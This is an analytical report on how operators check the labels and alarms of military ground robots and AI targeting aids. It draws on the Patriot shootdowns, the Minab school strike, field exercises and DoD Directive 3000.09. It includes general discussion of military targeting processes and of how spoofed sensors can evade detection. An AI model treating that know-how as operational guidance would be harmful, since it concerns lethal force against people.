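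The team controlled when attacks and alerts occurred but not how suspicious each officer was, so the design best supports the conclusion that undetected attacks are hard to handle and make people suspicious. To find out whether suspicion itself does harm, researchers could warn a random half of the officers that someone may have hacked the robot, then compare both halves on the same missions. They should score the officers' decisions separately from the time taken.

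Making operators less suspicious could easily backfire, because the officers who over-relied on the system during missed attacks presumably needed more suspicion, or needed it sooner. Gay and colleagues want operators to move quickly from suspicion to a good decision, which seems a better aim. *The Role of Human Operators' Suspicion in the Detection of Cyber Attacks* similarly treats suspicion as the step between normal work and reacting to an attack. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a report on the follow-up drone study, recommends keeping an appropriate level of suspicion even without an alert.

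### Responding to an alarm that is probably false

Attacks would be rare outside an experiment, so most alarms would probably be false. Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* reported on an Australian detector that researchers tested on a replica of a US Army ground vehicle. The detector stopped 99% of attacks of one type, with a false-positive rate below 2%. If those rates applied to each mission, with false alarms at 2%, and an opponent attacked one mission in 1,000, only about one alarm in 21 would be real. If the detector instead had a 2% chance of raising a false alarm each minute, about 70% of hour-long patrols would have at least one.

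Whether to stop the robot depends on the cost of each mistake. If *P* is the chance that the attack is real, stopping is the better choice when:

*P* × (harm from continuing under attack) > (1 − *P*) × (harm from stopping for nothing)

When only one alarm in 21 is real, stopping at every alarm makes sense only if continuing under attack is at least about 20 times as harmful as a needless stop. A robot that stops in the wrong street can leave a patrol without its camera, and soldiers may have to walk out to retrieve the robot. An opponent who learns that every alarm stops the robot could try to set off false alarms.

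The operator has other options:

| Response | What could go wrong in a real attack | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a second sensor | The opponent controls both sensors | Little, if software does it |
| Compare the video with a map | The video is false, or the operator misjudges it | Attention taken away from the street |
| Ignore the labels and keep driving | The opponent also controls the steering | Loss of the aid's help |
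| Drive by joystick | The opponent also controls the video or steering | More work for the operator |
| Stop the robot | The stop command may not work | Delay, and perhaps a stranded robot |

Software can check for a hacked sensor by comparing its position reading with a second sensor's, without interrupting the operator. But Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, explain that an attacker who controls enough sensors can avoid detection by changing the readings gradually. They therefore tested whether people could help, by having 36 participants supervise simulated drones and judge whether the view from a drone's camera matched its reported position on a map.

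Participants were wrong in 17% of 641 attempts. They most often compared road patterns, and were wrong 15% of the time when they did, against 20% for terrain and 19% for landmarks. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) also found no significant difference in correct detection between strategies.

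Even a check this error-prone is useful. Suppose an operator is wrong 17% of the time, whether or not there is an attack. If the video doesn't match the map, the chance that the alarm is real rises from about 5% to 19%. If it does match, the chance falls to about 1%. At 19%, stopping makes sense if continuing under attack would be at least about four times as harmful as a needless stop. Repeating the check would help less than these figures suggest, because the same person looking at the same view would probably make the same mistake.

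A ground-robot operator might find the check harder because a street-level camera mostly shows walls and shopfronts, whereas the drone participants could see road patterns from above. The experiment also relied on the camera showing the drone's true surroundings. If the opponent might have altered the video, the operator needs evidence that doesn't come through the robot, such as a report from a soldier who can see it or video from a separate drone overhead. Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, propose using test tasks to reveal a compromised robot and then restoring it, for example by reinstalling its system.

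An operator who doubts only the labels can ignore them and keep using the video, which lowers accuracy only slightly unless the aid is good. Taking over the driving is a greater burden, since joystick control noticeably increased workload in the 2008 reconnaissance missions.

Kim and colleagues planned to give drone pilots a similar choice. The pilots could reload the flight plan, switch to manual guidance, land, call in another drone, abandon the mission or ignore the alert. For some options, the Sentinel would estimate how long recovery would take and how much of the system would work afterwards. Ground robots have an advantage over drones because they can usually stop where they are while the operator checks.

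Operators would need to practise these choices. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators without special preparation could not respond in time or reliably choose a good solution. Alshammari's *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security* (2019), which used interviews and an experiment, also concluded that Air Force operators need training to detect and respond to attacks.

If an unarmed robot is watching an empty road, the operator should probably check the alarm briefly before stopping it. If the robot is armed or driving through a crowd, letting it continue while hacked could easily be more than 20 times as harmful as stopping it needlessly, so the operator should stop it at the first alarm.

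## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Minab strike of 2026

In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft that their computers had classified as incoming missiles, killing crew members. In 2026, a strike killed people at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to officials, an American database still listed the school as a military site. Neither case involved a ground robot, so they can't show how often a robot's aid mislabels people. They are useful because nobody died in the experiments when an operator accepted a wrong label, and armies seldom publish what happened when someone in a war acted on a wrong classification.

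### One minute to decide

A Patriot battery has a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar tracks, and a crew that can launch missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries' job in the Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

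Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, gives the fullest account of what followed. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

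They had little else to go on:

| Possible check | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Other units' picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery |
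| Waiting | The Army had trained crews to react quickly and engage early |

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of a reply as well as the flight profile. A crew member who took the missing reply as confirmation of the computer's classification would therefore have counted it twice. The British summary does not say whether anyone did this.

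The British board listed eight contributory factors. It considered the classification criteria far too broad, because the Army had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. An ordinary descent to an airfield met the criteria. The board also criticised the training, which taught crews to trust the system but put little effort into teaching them to recognise false alarms. Other factors included the rules for opening fire, missing communications equipment and a fault in the Tornado itself.

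US Central Command put more weight on the fault in the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the command's investigators concluded the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules were partly to blame. The board's explanation seems better, since some transponders will always fail and a sound procedure has to allow for that.

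The board's conclusion that the missing unencrypted codes made the accident more likely is less convincing, because it also thought that a power failure had probably silenced the Tornado's equipment. If the failure affected both encrypted and unencrypted signals, loading the codes would have made no difference.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected during the 30 days of the war, and about 41,000 coalition flights. That is roughly 4,600 friendly flights for every missile, though the board rounded it to 4,000. The signal detection rule sets the threshold for firing by the base rate and the harm from each type of error. At this ratio, it requires very strong evidence before anyone fires.

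If 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer the identification signal and missiles never answer, silence is 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. There would still be about 230 silent friendly flights for every missile. Even a crew that considered ignoring a missile ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft should fire only if the flight path is at least 23 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft. The odds that the Tornado was a missile were probably even lower, because the nine real missiles were ballistic and the board's summary mentions no anti-radiation missiles fired by Iraq.

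Of the 11 engagements by Patriot crews, nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The false-alarm rate seems far lower when measured per flight, at about one friendly aircraft shot down in 20,500 flights. We could better judge how well people caught the computer's errors if we knew how often it misclassified an aircraft and the crew held fire, but the published summary does not include that number.

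The board found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, with new displays and training to support it. But it acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require the automatic design. It also judged that the batteries had stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth. An operator who hesitated over every symbol could have let a missile through.

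More human control would have helped the Tornado only if the operators had also had better information. Another person who saw the same symbol and got no reply from the aircraft might well have fired too. A link to other radars or a map of the routes that returning aircraft used would have been more useful, because the Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures.

### The second shootdown

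On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18C back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, according to The Register (2004). The Defense Science Board says one aircraft was misclassified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, but it does not say which was which. Since the Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, the Navy jet must have been mistaken for a ballistic missile.

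The Tornado's crew died because a Patriot battery fired in self-defence, under rules that the British board considered too weak. Stricter self-defence rules would not necessarily have saved White, because his aircraft was mistaken for a ballistic missile, the threat that Patriot was there to stop.

There is also much less public evidence about the second crew. The board's summary does not describe what they saw, how long they had or what they could check. The board cautions that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified. It criticizes Patriot's automatic operation in general, but this does not establish that White died because the crew trusted the system too much.

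"Automation bias" only partly explains even the Tornado shootdown. The crew acted on a wrong classification, which counts as over-reliance, but nothing in the British summary suggests that they ignored evidence against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term to organisations as well as individuals, which fits better here because the Army had decided in advance how much its crews should trust the computer.

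### Does knowing about AI help?

One obvious remedy is to teach operators more about the software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) offers some evidence on this from a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

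The participants did the aircraft task that the West Point cadets later repeated. Some descriptions of the human or AI adviser made it sound more competent or better tested than others.

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall with a person's background in it (knowledge, familiarity and experience). People with no background would reject good advice, people with a little would accept too much because they overestimated their understanding, and people with the most would come closest to relying on it appropriately. The results broadly followed this pattern. People with the least experience were slightly more averse to the algorithm, those with low levels of knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also mattered.

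If the same holds for soldiers, a short course on a robot's aid could do harm by turning their scepticism into overconfidence. The experiment can't establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn could not assign people a background in AI, and those who know a lot about AI probably differ from other people in education and occupation too. An army could test the idea by randomly assigning soldiers to no course, a short one or a long one, then counting how many wrong labels each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected.

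Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing one system's weaknesses. According to the British board, the Patriot crew was fully trained, but that training didn't cover the system error that led to the shootdown.

Horowitz and Kahn defended studying the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. In their later work with Samotin, West Point cadets accepted wrong advice less often than comparable members of the public, which weakens that argument. The curve for soldiers might still have the same shape, but it probably has a different height.

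### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reported. By June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

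The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report based on officials who knew of the Pentagon's investigation. The officials said that satellite pictures had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings for years, and that some analysts had noticed the changes but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cited a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said that Central Command had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

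If these accounts are right, the record in Minab was wrong before any targeting software used it, whereas the mistake in Kuwait began when Patriot's computer misclassified an aircraft it was tracking. Even software that recognised every building perfectly could still have passed on the error in the Minab record.

For the same reason, a widely repeated accuracy figure for the American targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, explains little about the strike. Air Force Times cited Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those results are a good reason to check Maven's identifications, but nothing in the officials' accounts suggests that it misidentified the school in an image.

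### How much of it was AI?

Officials have given conflicting explanations for the error. In March, they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that a common kind of human error was more likely. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Later reports included AI among the causes. Officials in Chennamkulath's account described compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, summarised press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

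These accounts could all be partly true. An old record may have started the error, while haste and trust in the software may explain why nobody caught it. But most of the officials are anonymous, and insiders can have reasons to blame one cause over another. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, O'Connor reported. KEYT's source attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers.

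The investigators could show that over-reliance on AI contributed only if they established what Maven displayed about the site, how long the reviewers had, and what contrary evidence they could see. Semafor reported that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. It also reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relayed other outlets' reporting, says that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Approving the strike after seeing that note would be a very different mistake from approving it without being shown the note.

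The pace of the strikes makes a hurried review plausible. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at once, and they can begin weeks before a war, so each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention. If a careful comparison of old and new pictures takes an hour, 1,000 targets need 1,000 hours of work, which is half an hour each for 2,000 people but 50 hours each for 20.

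Kahn and colleagues note that, before 2026, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. An army that uses such software to cut staff may also cut the people who would have noticed a playground. It is unknown whether this happened in the Iran campaign.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. He thought checking the result afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) attempted such a check for the American campaign in Somalia, and found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced Maven, with no evidence that the software reduced it. The increase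 could have other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules, so it does not show that Maven was responsible. The findings do count against assuming that the software protects civilians.

Software might also help to catch outdated records. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, with a human reviewing any mismatch. This looks promising because the map is a separate source of evidence. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. If such a check had flagged 2% of them, there would have been about 260 to review, or seven a day. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). But if the new checks use the same database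 as the old ones, they will repeat its mistakes.

### The same mistakes on a street

A ground-robot operator would share some of these conditions:

| | Tornado crew's attackers | Minab reviewers | Ground-robot operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About a minute | Short, according to officials | Seconds to minutes, often with the option to wait |
| Evidence in front of them | A radar symbol and a missing reply | Probably an outdated record | Live video of the person |
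| Possible independent evidence | Other radars, out of reach | Newer pictures, analysts' notes, public maps | Nearby soldiers, a drone, local people |
| Danger to the person deciding | Apparently immediate | None from the target | Usually small, unless the robot is close by |

Time pressure is the factor that applies least to ground robots. The Patriot crew thought a missile was about to hit them. An operator some distance from an unarmed robot can let a man with a long bundle walk another 20 metres and look again, and the worst immediate result may be the loss of the robot. The operator doesn't have that advantage if a patrol is walking just behind the robot or a car is speeding towards a checkpoint.

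The lesson about depending on one source applies better to ground robots. The operator can look at the person, which the Patriot crew could not do, but usually through the same camera the aid uses to produce its label. If the operator can see only a dark shape under a coat, their agreement with the aid adds little evidence, much as the missing reply added nothing to Patriot's classification. A soldier on the next corner can provide evidence that the camera can't.

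Operators could also get into the habit of approving the aid's "non-insurgent" labels, which armies may not expect. In the market with 5 insurgents among 100 people, these labels are right more than 99% of the time, so an operator could easily get used to approving them and miss an attacker. Two in three "insurgent" flags are wrong, so an operator who checks them will soon learn not to press Accept automatically. Training could make the habit worse for either kind of label, as it did for Patriot crews, if instructors praise speed and never include a wrong label.

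The operator may also create the kind of record that apparently failed in Minab. Once someone accepts an "insurgent" label, it goes into a spot report, which an officer may read days later without having seen the video. By then the man may have left and a family may have moved into the house. If the report included the picture, the time and the reason for the label, the officer could see how old and how weak the evidence was. An expiry date would also help, because someone would have to look at the house again before anyone attacked it.

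## Ground robots in field trials, exercises and war

Researchers and armies have tested ground robots on training sites and firing ranges as well as in simulators, and Ukraine sends thousands of them to the front. The trials on these sites and ranges used real terrain and radio links but mostly did not measure wrong labels. They are a better guide to whether soldiers have the time and attention to check an aid than to how often soldiers catch its mistakes.

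### Trials with real vehicles

A soldier on foot can use a robot's pictures to see what he is about to walk into. In *Close Target Reconnaissance*, 22 men each patrolled 2 km of a military site built like a town, where they met civilians, suspects and improvised bombs. They carried a small display for one eye that showed a route map and, for one of the two groups, pictures from an unmanned vehicle 20 to 50 metres ahead.

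The men with the pictures responded to threats more slowly and took longer to understand a situation. They also reported a higher workload and more frustration, and had more trouble paying attention to their surroundings.

The pictures gave them very little warning in return. A man walking at one metre a second reaches a spot 20 to 50 seconds after the robot, and he has to look away from the street to see the pictures. The researchers attributed the difficulty partly to the novelty of the equipment and partly to how they had used it in the study, so practice might help. If the groups were equal, each had 11 men, and a difference between them would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A significant delay in this trial would therefore have been large, although small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

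The researchers recommended more training and new roles in the combat team. For example, one soldier could watch the robot's screen while the others watch the street. The others would hear "man with a rifle on the left" without seeing the screen, so only the soldier watching it could catch a wrong label.

Daniel Yurkovich, a US Marine Corps major, tried to build people's trust in a robot before they worked with it. In *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), 40 participants played a video game about a ground robot and then worked with a real one at an urban training site. One group used the game to learn what the robot could do, and the other used it to "train" the robot's behaviour. During the live task, participants also did a visual attention task, and Yurkovich recorded how often they looked at the robot's screen.

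The groups did not differ significantly in signs of trust or in performance on the attention task. With 20 people in each group, though, an experiment like this would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. In the live task, a hidden person also seems to have stood in for the robot's software, a common method called "Wizard of Oz". If the robot performed much the same for both groups, they had little reason to trust it differently.

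Yurkovich suggested that people may prefer a robot they have trained themselves. He cited a trend in whether participants chose autonomous or remote control, and the extra time the training group spent in the game. The extra time is weak evidence, since training a robot probably takes longer than reading about one.

Soldiers can also decline the help. In 2020, at Fort Carson, Colorado, the US Army tested crews that paired a crewed vehicle with an armed robotic one in live-fire gunnery and training exercises. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues found that the crews often reached qualifying gunnery scores but reported only low to moderate trust. The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology, even after substantial training. The researchers thought one reason might be that the system was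 new to the soldiers and still early in its development.

The qualifying scores don't show that the automation helped, because a crew that searches and aims by hand can also qualify. Low trust may have been the right response to an early prototype. To find out, the Army would need to compare the same crews with the automation on and off, and count how often they picked the wrong target in each case.

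Brewer and colleagues also analysed what the crews said to each other. The better crews spoke more formally and used more words about seeing and hearing. This could just be a sign of a well-drilled crew, but the habit would be useful with an aid. A soldier who says "I see a long object under his coat" instead of "insurgent on the left" gives the next soldier something to check.

### Exercise Haraka Storm

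The British Army has used a tracked robot called the Gereon in two rounds of Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya. In the 2025 round, the anti-tank platoon of 2nd Battalion, The Royal Regiment of Scotland, played the enemy. *UGVs put to the test*, an article in the British Army's magazine Soldier, reports that the platoon covered the robot with foliage and sent it up to 10 km forward to watch the other side. Captain Nathan McCrae, the platoon commander, said it took about 40 minutes to get a good view, significantly less time than a patrol would need. He would rather send the robot than eight soldiers into uncertain terrain.

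In *Unbemannte Systeme im Aufklärungs- & Wirkverbund* (2025), ARX Robotics, the robot's maker, describes what the software did and urges Germany to add ground robots to its own reconnaissance and strike system. When the robot detected enemy vehicles, its software automatically classified the threat. The robot then sent their location and live video to the command post, where the commander saw the pictures and data alongside a recommendation from a decision-support system. After the commander decided to attack, soldiers launched a loitering munition, a small drone that can wait in the air before diving into a target. The robot sent the munition updated pictures and later confirmed the hit. The entire process, including the commander's check, took a few minutes.

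This check was much easier than deciding whether a man in a market is an insurgent. Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm* reported that the target was an imitation armoured vehicle, and an exercise has clear rules about who the enemy is. Even vehicles are harder to identify as enemy in a real war, because recognising a vehicle's type doesn't always show which side it belongs to; Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use Soviet-designed tanks.

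ARX Robotics also reported that the system completed 15 out of 15 missions, in difficult weather and varying light. This is encouraging, but a system that failed 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of 15 successes in a row. Mission completion also doesn't measure whether the labels were correct. If the robot had labelled three passing lorries as threats and the commander had dismissed them, the mission could still have counted as a success, even though an operator would want to know about those false alarms.

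West reported that in the 2026 round, two Gereons worked with soldiers from 4 Brigade and sent targets into ASGARD, the Army's AI-enabled targeting network. If the process was like the previous year's, a commander checked each target against pictures from the robot before anyone attacked it.

The Army has also used the Gereon further forward. According to the company, an exercise in Estonia earlier in 2026 showed that the robot could work up to 20 km ahead of the troops. That distance keeps soldiers out of danger, but it also means that none of them is close enough to check a target's label by eye.

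### Ten times faster than what?

ARX said that its robots made the Army's "sense-decide-effect" process ten times faster in the 2026 exercise. Szondy (2026) stated this as fact in the headline *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*. West's report of the company's claim includes no times, baseline or accuracy figures.

The name of the process suggests that timing began when a sensor found the target and ended with the strike. If that took five minutes with the robot, a tenfold speedup means the old process took 50. Including the time needed to get into position could give a very different ratio. Suppose a patrol has to walk 10 km at 4 km an hour before its 50-minute process begins, for a total of 200 minutes. A robot that takes 40 minutes to get into position and five to complete the process needs 45. The new method is then about 4.4 times as fast overall, although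 the part from detection to strike is ten times as fast.

A tenfold gain also puts a limit on how long the human check can take. If the check takes the same time as before, then:

largest possible speed-up = total time before / time for the check

If checking the target took a commander 5 of the original 50 minutes and still takes 5, the process could become ten times faster only if every other step took no time. If the check took 2 minutes, the other 48 would have to shrink to 3. So either the check was already very short or the new system shortened it. A shorter check could be an improvement if live video replaced a radio description, or the commander may have looked less carefully.

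A faster strike can be more accurate when the target is moving. A vehicle at 30 km an hour covers 25 km in 50 minutes but only 2.5 km in five, and munitions sent to its old position may hit whoever is there now. This is a good reason to pass on a correct label quickly, but passing labels on faster also leaves people less time to correct a wrong one.

The Army could test the claim by having units find the same targets, mixed in with civilian vehicles and decoys, with and without the robot. It should then publish how long each step took and how many wrong targets got through. A system that was four times faster with no extra mistakes would probably be more useful than one that was ten times faster but sometimes struck the wrong vehicle.

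### Four robots at Fort Knox

DARPA tested four ground robots together on 15 October 2026 at Fort Knox, Kentucky. In *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, Campbell and Slayton (2026) report that one robot, guided by satellite images, climbed a hill while the others waited. It stopped halfway up when it detected a potential target, and two others moved forward to support it. A simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away.

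The software was meant to find possible enemy targets. A human operator could review what the robots found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA as saying that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement". Neither account reports how long the review took or how many objects the robots wrongly marked.

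Satellite images could make the robots' flags much more reliable. In the market, only 32% of flags were right because insurgents were rare. If satellite images directed the same aid to places where half of the objects were targets, 90% of its flags would be right. This assumes that the satellite and the robot make independent mistakes, but an inflatable tank might fool both.

The word "autonomous" can also give the wrong impression of what engineers have achieved, because a robot that drives itself may be no better than any other at recognising a rifle. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the agency's RACER programme as a revolution in off-road robotics. The programme developed vehicles that drive themselves over rough ground, and army engineers used a large one in an obstacle-breaching demonstration in October 2025.

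The test was a proof of concept. Jason Gregory, DARPA's deputy programme manager, told Campbell and Slayton that it was meant to explore operational value and technical challenges. The US military's European Command had asked whether such robots could find enemy forces ahead of American troops. The ratio of people to machines may be the test's most important feature for that purpose. A photograph from the day shows one operator supervising all four vehicles, and that person could have four sets of labels to check.

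### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine uses far more ground robots than any exercise does. Its defence minister said the robots completed more than 9,000 frontline missions in March 2026, or about 290 a day, and the country contracted 25,000 robots for the first half of the year, according to SOFX.

*Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes an early large attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which Ukrainian forces used dozens of ground robots and small attack drones against Russian positions. Some robots watched the enemy, some cleared mines and some fired machine guns, and all needed human operators. Robots also took part in Operation Vivaldi, the Ukrainian counter-offensive around Lyman that the armed forces made public in September 2026.

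In these accounts, the operator identifies the target from the robot's video, with no software label to accept or reject. The robot supplies the camera and sometimes the gun. Some Ukrainian robots may well run software that labels people or vehicles, but the 9,000 missions can't all be counted as tests of it, because many ground-robot jobs don't need it. The Gereon's maker told Janes that the robot has done surveillance and carried weapons in Ukraine, but has also carried supplies, retrieved the dead and evacuated wounded soldiers, which took 17 hours in one case.

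Experience like this is good evidence that a robot is tough and that its radio link works. The commander of 4 Brigade, quoted in West's article, was therefore partly right to welcome equipment "proven on the battlefield in Ukraine". But carrying wounded men for 17 hours does not test a robot's target-recognition software.

The setting also differs from that of a search for insurgents. Many civilians have fled the areas nearest the front, so people there are far more likely to be soldiers than people in a market are. An aid's reliability at the front is therefore a poor guide to its reliability in a town.

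### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate, and it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

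The directive also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, to show that a weapon will work as intended. Developers must provide controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on what the system is doing and clear ways to turn it on and off. The armed services must train the operators. Some kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

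The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this 2023 wording the most commonly cited definition. The directive is department policy, not law, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. It binds only American forces, so it does not cover the British robots in Kenya.

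If an operator actually chose the target at Fort Knox, the system was semi-autonomous under the directive. Semi-autonomous weapons may find, track and prioritise possible targets, as long as an operator controls which ones to attack. They must still meet the test and training requirements, but they generally do not need special approval from senior officials. A system still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator presses "approve" for every target, even though that operator is selecting targets in name only.

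### A label can lead to a strike by another weapon

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a robot that carries only a camera, even when the robot's labels go to people who have missiles.

In Kenya in 2025, the Gereon was involved in every stage of the strike, from finding the vehicle to confirming the hit, although it didn't fire anything. AI on a U-2 spy plane played a similar part in a US Air Force exercise. Fortune (2020) reported that the Air Force presented the AI as a reconnaissance tool, and that the reconnaissance helped select targets for a missile strike in the exercise. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said it was only a small step from there to software that directs lethal action.

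Even without that step, a wrong label from an unarmed robot's aid can get someone killed. Suppose a commander orders a strike on one in ten of the people whom a robot operator reports. In the market, the aid wrongly flags an average of 9.5 people per patrol. An operator who catches nine in ten of these mistakes still reports about one innocent person per patrol, which leads to about one strike on an innocent person every ten patrols. If the operator accepts every flag, there is almost one such strike per patrol on average.

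Hepworth and colleagues also argue that software that only combines sensor data into a shared picture, without recommending anything, still influences what people know and so may influence what they decide. They add that this is true of every piece of information a person considers. That is the best argument against treating every camera as a weapon. Soldiers have always acted on scouts' reports, and commanders must follow the rule of distinction whatever the source.

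But a scout who reports an insurgent can be asked how he knows, and he can't report 40 people an hour. Armies could keep unarmed robots outside the weapons policy and still apply its testing standard to any label that may reach a targeting network. That would also cover old database labels, the kind of record officials blamed for the strike in Minab.

### How many labels can one person check?

Human judgement takes time, and a simple calculation shows when an operator will run out of it:

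review load = (labels per hour × seconds per check) / seconds available for checking per hour

Suppose a robot passes 300 people an hour in streets like the market, where the aid flags 14 people in every 100, or 42 an hour. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, checking everyone flagged takes 21 minutes. If the radio, the map and the route leave the operator only 20 minutes an hour for checking, the load is 105%. At any load above 100%, the operator has to rush or skip some checks.

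| What the operator checks | Time needed per hour | Review load |
|---|---|---|
| Flags from one robot | 21 minutes | 105% |
| Flags from one robot, plus a 5-second look at everyone else | 42.5 minutes | 213% |
| Flags from four robots | 84 minutes | 420% |
| Flags from one robot with a 2% false-alarm rate | 9.6 minutes | 48% |

Even one robot gives this operator slightly too much work. With four robots, the operator has about 7 seconds to check each flag, as little time as some of the West Point cadets had to identify an aircraft in a still picture. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% more than halves the work without requiring the operator to check flags any faster.

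An exercise with vehicles may never reveal this problem. If a robot on open ground reports three vehicles an hour and the commander spends a minute on each, checking takes three minutes of each hour. A commander who copes easily with that in Kenya could be overwhelmed by the same network in a town.

Even a load below 100% can cause delays, because people don't appear at regular intervals. Consider a soldier who does nothing but check flags, at 30 seconds each. If the flags arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a check begins:

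wait = (load × seconds per check) / (2 × (1 − load))

At 60 flags an hour, the operator is busy half the time and the average wait is 15 seconds. At 108 an hour, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 2 minutes 15 seconds, long enough for the flagged person to walk about 190 metres. At 114 an hour, the wait is nearly five minutes. Crowds would make the waits longer because they produce many flags at once. If an army plans to keep operators busy all the time, they will therefore end up checking people who have already left.

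Slowing a ground robot down can reduce the number of flags its operator has to check. Where most people are sitting at stalls or standing still, halving the robot's speed halves the number of new people who come into view each hour. The army could also add a second person to check flags or have the software rank them by urgency. Ranking doesn't reduce the total work, though, and when there isn't time to check every flag, the software's ranking determines which people go unchecked.

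The 30 seconds and the 20 minutes are assumptions. Armies could easily measure both by timing operators on a training street with realistic crowds, radio traffic and wrong labels. Accuracy matters as much as speed, because an operator who accepts every label can clear a very long queue.

### Commanding robots instead of controlling them

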